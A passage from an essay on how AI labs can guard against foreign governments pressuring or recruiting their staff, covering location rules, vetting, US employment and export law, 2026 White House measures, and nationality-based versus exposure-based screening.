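Nationality partly affects how much pressure a government can put on an employee. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and a consulate can refuse to renew a passport. But gaining another citizenship does not always end a government's power over someone. Iran does not recognise a second citizenship, so its officials may treat an Iranian who has become American as only Iranian when she lands in Tehran.

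Jurisdiction-aware staffing means deciding what access each person may have based partly on which governments can put pressure on them. To do this, a lab needs the information in the last column of the table, which is harder to fill in than the other two.

### What platforms did about location

Governments find it easiest to pressure people within reach of their own police. The Washington Post reported that in September 2021, Russian agents went to the home of Google's top executive in Russia and gave her 24 hours to have an opposition voting app removed from Google's store or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under another name, but the agents found her there, and Google removed the app within hours. Google moved most of its staff out of Russia the following year.

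China had similar power over Zoom. The authorities blocked the service in September 2019, and Zoom's plan to restore it included naming an employee to deal with law enforcement. The company had more than 700 research and development staff in China at the start of 2020. That June, after the Tiananmen meetings, Zoom said it would no longer let Chinese government requests affect anyone outside mainland China. When prosecutors charged its liaison in December, Zoom said it had also restricted its China-based employees' access to its global production network, the live systems that carry customers' meetings.

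That was a sensible response to what the liaison allegedly did, because an employee who cannot reach those systems cannot close a meeting in California. But Zoom kept engineers in China who could still write code for the product, so it also depended on colleagues elsewhere to review that code.

GitLab, which hosts software code for other companies, restricted where some staff could live before any known incident. In October 2019 its executives decided not to hire people living in China or Russia as support or site reliability engineers, who have access to customers' data. Employees already in those jobs could not move to either country. GitLab said several large customers had raised concerns. Its head of risk and compliance objected that the company was discriminating, and resigned.

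GitLab's rule was based on residence, regardless of nationality, so a Russian living in Berlin could take the job. Such a rule is easy to check and does not require anyone to judge a colleague's loyalty. It would not have excluded Abouammo or Alzabarah from Twitter, because both worked in the United States.

Lab staff in the most sensitive roles mostly work in the US and UK, so labs already have most of the benefit of a location rule. The remaining exposure is in sales and support offices elsewhere, and in foreign data centres such as the one OpenAI is developing with partners in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and Anthropic have both expanded into India, whose government, Peiter Zatko alleged, forced Twitter to hire its agent. A salesperson in Bengaluru doesn't need to open users' conversations or copy weights, so a lab can block access to both with little disruption.

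### Relatives, property and travel

A foreign government can reach an employee in San Francisco through other people. In SecurityWeek's *Twitter Spy Case Highlights Risks for Big Tech Platforms*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier said that big technology firms hire engineers from all over the world, which lets intelligence services seek out and pressure expatriates from their own countries. He added that a contest between Russia and Twitter was "not a fair fight".

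Anthropic already applies similar reasoning to its customers. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies that are majority-owned from regions such as China, wherever those companies operate, because the law there can compel them to hand over data. An employee with parents and a house in Shenzhen might be in a similar position, though the comparison is imperfect because parents don't control an employee as owners control a company, and only give a government a way to threaten the employee.

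Travel brings the employee back within reach of the police. A lab can lend travellers a laptop that holds no research, suspend their access to weights and conversations until they return, and give them a number to call if officials question them. After the trip, someone at the lab can ask whether anything odd happened. These steps also protect travellers, who can truthfully tell officials that their access is suspended. They don't protect what a researcher remembers, so a few people who know the newest methods may need a longer talk before some trips.

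A lab would be foolish to forbid the visits, because an employee whose mother is dying may go anyway and say nothing.

### How vetting works

1. **Identity.** The lab checks that the applicant is the person in the documents and the person it interviewed. Someone should meet the new employee before handing over a laptop.
2. **Work history and outside roles.** The lab contacts former employers and universities through numbers it finds itself, and asks about directorships, advisory work, investments and foreign talent plans. It can search company registers abroad for roles the applicant left out.
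3. **Foreign payments.** It asks about salaries, grants, loans and valuable gifts from foreign governments or companies they control.
4. **Exposure to pressure.** It asks whether any government could threaten the person or someone close to them, and what would help.
5. **A decision about access.** An awkward answer need not cost anyone the job. The lab might hire the person and delay access to unreleased weights.
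6. **Repeat checks.** The lab asks again every year or so, and whenever someone moves to more sensitive work.

Both men at Twitter were recruited after they had joined, so only repeat checks had much chance of detecting them. Even then, Abouammo's money would have been hard to find because it went to a Lebanese account in his father's name. The OpenAI engineer's outside ties were easier to find. Bhutia's *Espionage Comes For AI* reports that public records and press coverage linked the engineer to a group of Saudi technology professionals who advised Saudi organisations, including the state social insurance agency. He was also a venture partner at a Riyadh firm whose partners included a Saudi prince. Bhutia notes that none of this proves the engineer acted for a government.

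When Twitter hired its two insiders, most private employers checked for criminal records or bankruptcy, but none made any real check for threats from states, according to John Dickson, a former US Air Force information warfare officer. He was speaking to the news agency AFP, in an article carried by SecurityWeek.

A government can ask much more when it decides whether to clear someone for classified work:

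| Matter | Private employer in the US | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Must check the right to work, but usually can't limit jobs to citizens | US citizens, with rare exceptions |
| Money | Mostly what the applicant discloses; credit checks need consent, and California allows them only for certain jobs | Detailed questions, and a signed release for financial records |
| Relatives and foreign contacts | May ask, but risks a discrimination claim over how it uses the answers | Detailed questions about relatives, close contacts and travel |
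| Lie detector | Federal law forbids it in most cases | Some agencies require it |
| After hiring | Depends on consent and employment law | Continuous checks of official records, plus a duty to report foreign contacts |

A lab can't order security clearances for its researchers as it might order background checks, because the government grants clearances to people who need classified information, usually for a contract. Clearances also wouldn't rule out spying. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, held one for the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow and passed two lie-detector tests in that time.

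The clearance rules are still worth copying in how they treat relatives abroad. Once an applicant has shown citizenship, having relatives abroad is not an automatic bar. Officials judge each case by which country the relatives live in, how close the applicant is to them and whether the applicant might be forced to choose between them and the United States.

### What the labs say they do

Constantin, summarising the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. In August 2025 OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security worldwide. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence to watch its own staff in "internal risk" jobs, and a former CIA deputy director sits on its national security advisory council. Anthropic warns in its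 stock market filing that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join.

OpenAI also briefs staff on how spies approach people. In one example, Russian operatives sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms and later tried other women and men, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. Security rules at the leading labs include using privacy screens on trains and wiping whiteboards before the cleaners arrive.

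Former intelligence officers know how spies are recruited and whom to call at the FBI. But none of these accounts explains what Anthropic's "strict" vetting includes, how many applicants it rejects or how often the company repeats it. Users outside the United States may also worry about former American intelligence officers overseeing the staff who protect their conversations. Nobody has shown that any of these hires acts for the US government, but the lab should log and review their access like everyone else's.

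### What US law allows

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry, so a lab that size can't turn away an American because her parents came from China. The Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that the act does not forbid discrimination by citizenship, unless the employer is using it as cover for discrimination by national origin.

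The Immigration and Nationality Act fills part of that gap by forbidding employers with more than three staff to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and permanent residents, but not people on ordinary work visas. Permanent residents lose the protection if they wait too long to apply for citizenship, but the OpenAI engineer, a permanent resident since 2020, was probably still protected when the company hired him.

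People who want labs to prefer Americans can cite a clause in the same act that lets an employer choose a citizen over a non-citizen, but only when the two are equally qualified. The clause does not override the ban on national-origin discrimination. An older civil rights law, Section 1981, also gives some non-citizens a way to sue. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California held that the law protects citizens as well, in a case brought by an American who said Meta had preferred visa holders.

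Both main laws have exceptions for national security. Under Title VII, an employer may refuse someone who has not met a security requirement that a statute or presidential order attaches to the job. Under the immigration law, it may insist on citizenship where a law, regulation, presidential order or government contract requires it. A lab's own fear of spies, even if reasonable, doesn't qualify for either exception. A team on a classified contract may therefore have to be all citizens, but the lab can't use that contract to justify a citizens-only rule for everyone else.

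The immigration law covers hiring and firing but not work assignments, so a lab has more freedom in deciding which projects a visa holder joins, though it still can't base those decisions on origin. British law is stricter about nationality, because the Equality Act 2010 treats it as part of race, although the Act allows proportionate steps to safeguard national security.

### Export rules inside an office

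US export rules can apply to a conversation between colleagues in the same office. If an employee shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in San Francisco, the Commerce Department treats that as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export", and the employer may need a licence first. The rule generally looks at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a Chinese-born engineer who has become Canadian counts as Canadian.

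The rule does not cover permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum. The OpenAI engineer had a green card, so an export rule aimed at Saudi nationals would not have covered him.

A lab has to check each kind of technology against the department's control list. The list includes some knowledge about advanced chips, and published research is generally exempt. Being valuable does not by itself make an unpublished training method controlled. In January 2025 the department issued a rule adding the weights of the most capable closed models to the list, but in May, just before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

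Employers sometimes read these rules too broadly. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had rejected refugees and people with asylum and wrongly claimed that export law required this. The department dropped the case in 2025, so no court ruled on the allegation. A lab can avoid the problem by hiring first and then working out which projects need a licence.

### Washington's measures in 2026

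On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. They "may include" sharing threat intelligence, testing systems together and "assisting with personnel vetting". The public text doesn't require a lab to accept that help, vet anyone or exclude foreign nationals. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which might go further.

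Government help with vetting could reveal things that no commercial background check would find, such as that an applicant's supposed former employer is a front for an intelligence service. But the lab would need to know what the agency does with the names of applicants, and an applicant rejected on secret information would have little chance to correct a mistake.

Trump signed the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September. Its announced purpose was to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Press reports of the order mention no rule on who may work at a lab.

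On the same day, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an industry accord. It calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). These terms concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems, and none deals with vetting or nationality. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

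In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors may need deep access to check those controls. If so, the accord will increase the number of people a foreign government might want to recruit, but it does not specify how anyone should vet them.

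### The argument over foreign nationals

Some investors and founders of defence companies want labs to prefer American citizens, and a Pentagon official has cited Anthropic's employees with ties to China. A government has more ways to influence its own citizens, who may owe it legal duties and have parents it can threaten, and it can offer them a home if they are caught. Their case therefore doesn't depend on foreigners being less honest. Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was in Saudi Arabia soon after Twitter confronted him, while Abouammo, an American, stayed and went to prison. Two men are a tiny sample, but nationality may be a better guide to where an insider can flee than to who becomes one.

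Bhutia reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said on a podcast that he was "90 percent" certain China has spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI. No public case confirms his estimate. Even if he is right, the spies may not be Chinese nationals.

OpenAI has argued for welcoming foreign staff. In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of its national security team, called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asked for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026, *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*). OpenAI has an obvious interest in hiring whom it likes, but it is right about how much American AI depends on people from abroad. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had a first degree from China and 37% had one from the United States, according to MacroPolo, a think tank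 that tracked AI talent.

Turning such people away can help the country that lab security is meant to guard against. Qian Xuesen, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. After five years under partial house arrest, he left for China and led its missile development.

Suspicion can also drive out people whom nobody has accused. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage in which it also prosecuted academics. Several were acquitted or had their charges dropped. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States, and 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. Worried academics may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

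Mulligan's proposal for a faster path to citizenship would help security in one way. A worker on a visa needs a valid passport from home and may have to leave the country soon after losing a job, and citizenship removes both worries. But it would not protect relatives who still live in the home country, such as a father in Riyadh. The export rules would also stop applying to the employee, so labs would still need to ask employees about pressure from abroad.

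### How well nationality predicts

Abouammo was a US citizen, so a citizens-only rule would have let Twitter hire the only person a jury has convicted in the Saudi case. But nationality can still be a useful predictor despite one exception. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours immigration, counted 1,485 people identified as committing espionage or related crimes on US soil between 1990 and 2019. The yearly rate was about one in 2.2 million for people born abroad, roughly six times the rate of one in 13.1 million for people born in the United States. His foreign-born group includes naturalised citizens. If investigators look harder at immigrants, they will also catch more of them, but that greater scrutiny probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

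Suppose foreign nationals at a lab are six times as likely as citizens to be agents. The lab employs 3,000 citizens and 2,000 foreign nationals, and two of these employees are agents, as in the earlier monitoring example.

Expected agents among citizens: 3,000 × 1/7,500 = 0.4

Expected agents among foreign nationals: 2,000 × 6/7,500 = 1.6

If the lab replaced all 2,000 foreign nationals with citizens, the expected number of agents would fall from 2 to about 0.7. But the lab would break the law and dismiss about 1,250 honest people for every agent removed. The 0.7 figure holds only if governments do not react. An intelligence service that could no longer recruit foreign nationals would approach more citizens, and it could still accept volunteers such as Ames, an American who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell secrets. Access tiering can shrink the pool of useful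 recruits much further without dismissing anyone.

### Asking about pressure instead

An exposure rule would ask everyone in a sensitive job the same questions, whatever their passport. The known cases suggest what it might have found:

| Insider | Would a citizens-only rule have excluded him? | What questions about exposure might have found |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | No | Regular dealings with Saudi officials, and an expensive gift |
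| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter (charged) | Yes | A Saudi scholarship, a job search at home and his father's problem |
| OpenAI engineer (charged) | Yes | A role at a Riyadh firm and contact with a royal |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Yes | Two companies in China and an application for state support |

The exposure column looks better partly because of hindsight, since plenty of engineers had scholarships and want to go home one day. A person who has already agreed to help a government will also lie. Ding, for example, hid his companies. The questions work best on someone who is under pressure but has not yet given in, which is also when the lab can do the most good.

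Exposure also overlaps with nationality. If a lab keeps everyone with parents in China away from its best projects, it has in effect restored a nationality rule, and its employees could sue. It is safer to discuss the answer with the employee first. An exposed researcher might keep the same work if a second person approves large downloads and the lab provides a travel laptop and a named person to call. If the lab limits someone's access, it should be able to explain why lighter measures would not be enough, and it should review the decision when the family's situation changes.

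The answers need strict protection. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A lab's list of employees with vulnerable relatives would be just as useful to a foreign intelligence recruiter. The lab should keep the list away from managers and out of ordinary personnel files, and record no more than it needs. An entry such as "Close family in a country of concern, reviewed in March" may be enough, without the parents' names and address.

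Employees will answer honestly only if they expect help. A lab can pay for a lawyer who represents the employee, put the family in touch with the FBI or British police, and cover the cost of moving relatives who want to leave. Even $500,000 for one family would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The lab should also promise that reporting a threat will not reduce the employee's pay or rank, and keep that promise where colleagues can see it.

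Some relatives cannot or will not leave. In that case, the lab can offer the employee a move to work that doesn't interest the government. If police visit the parents again, the employee can truthfully say that the access is gone.
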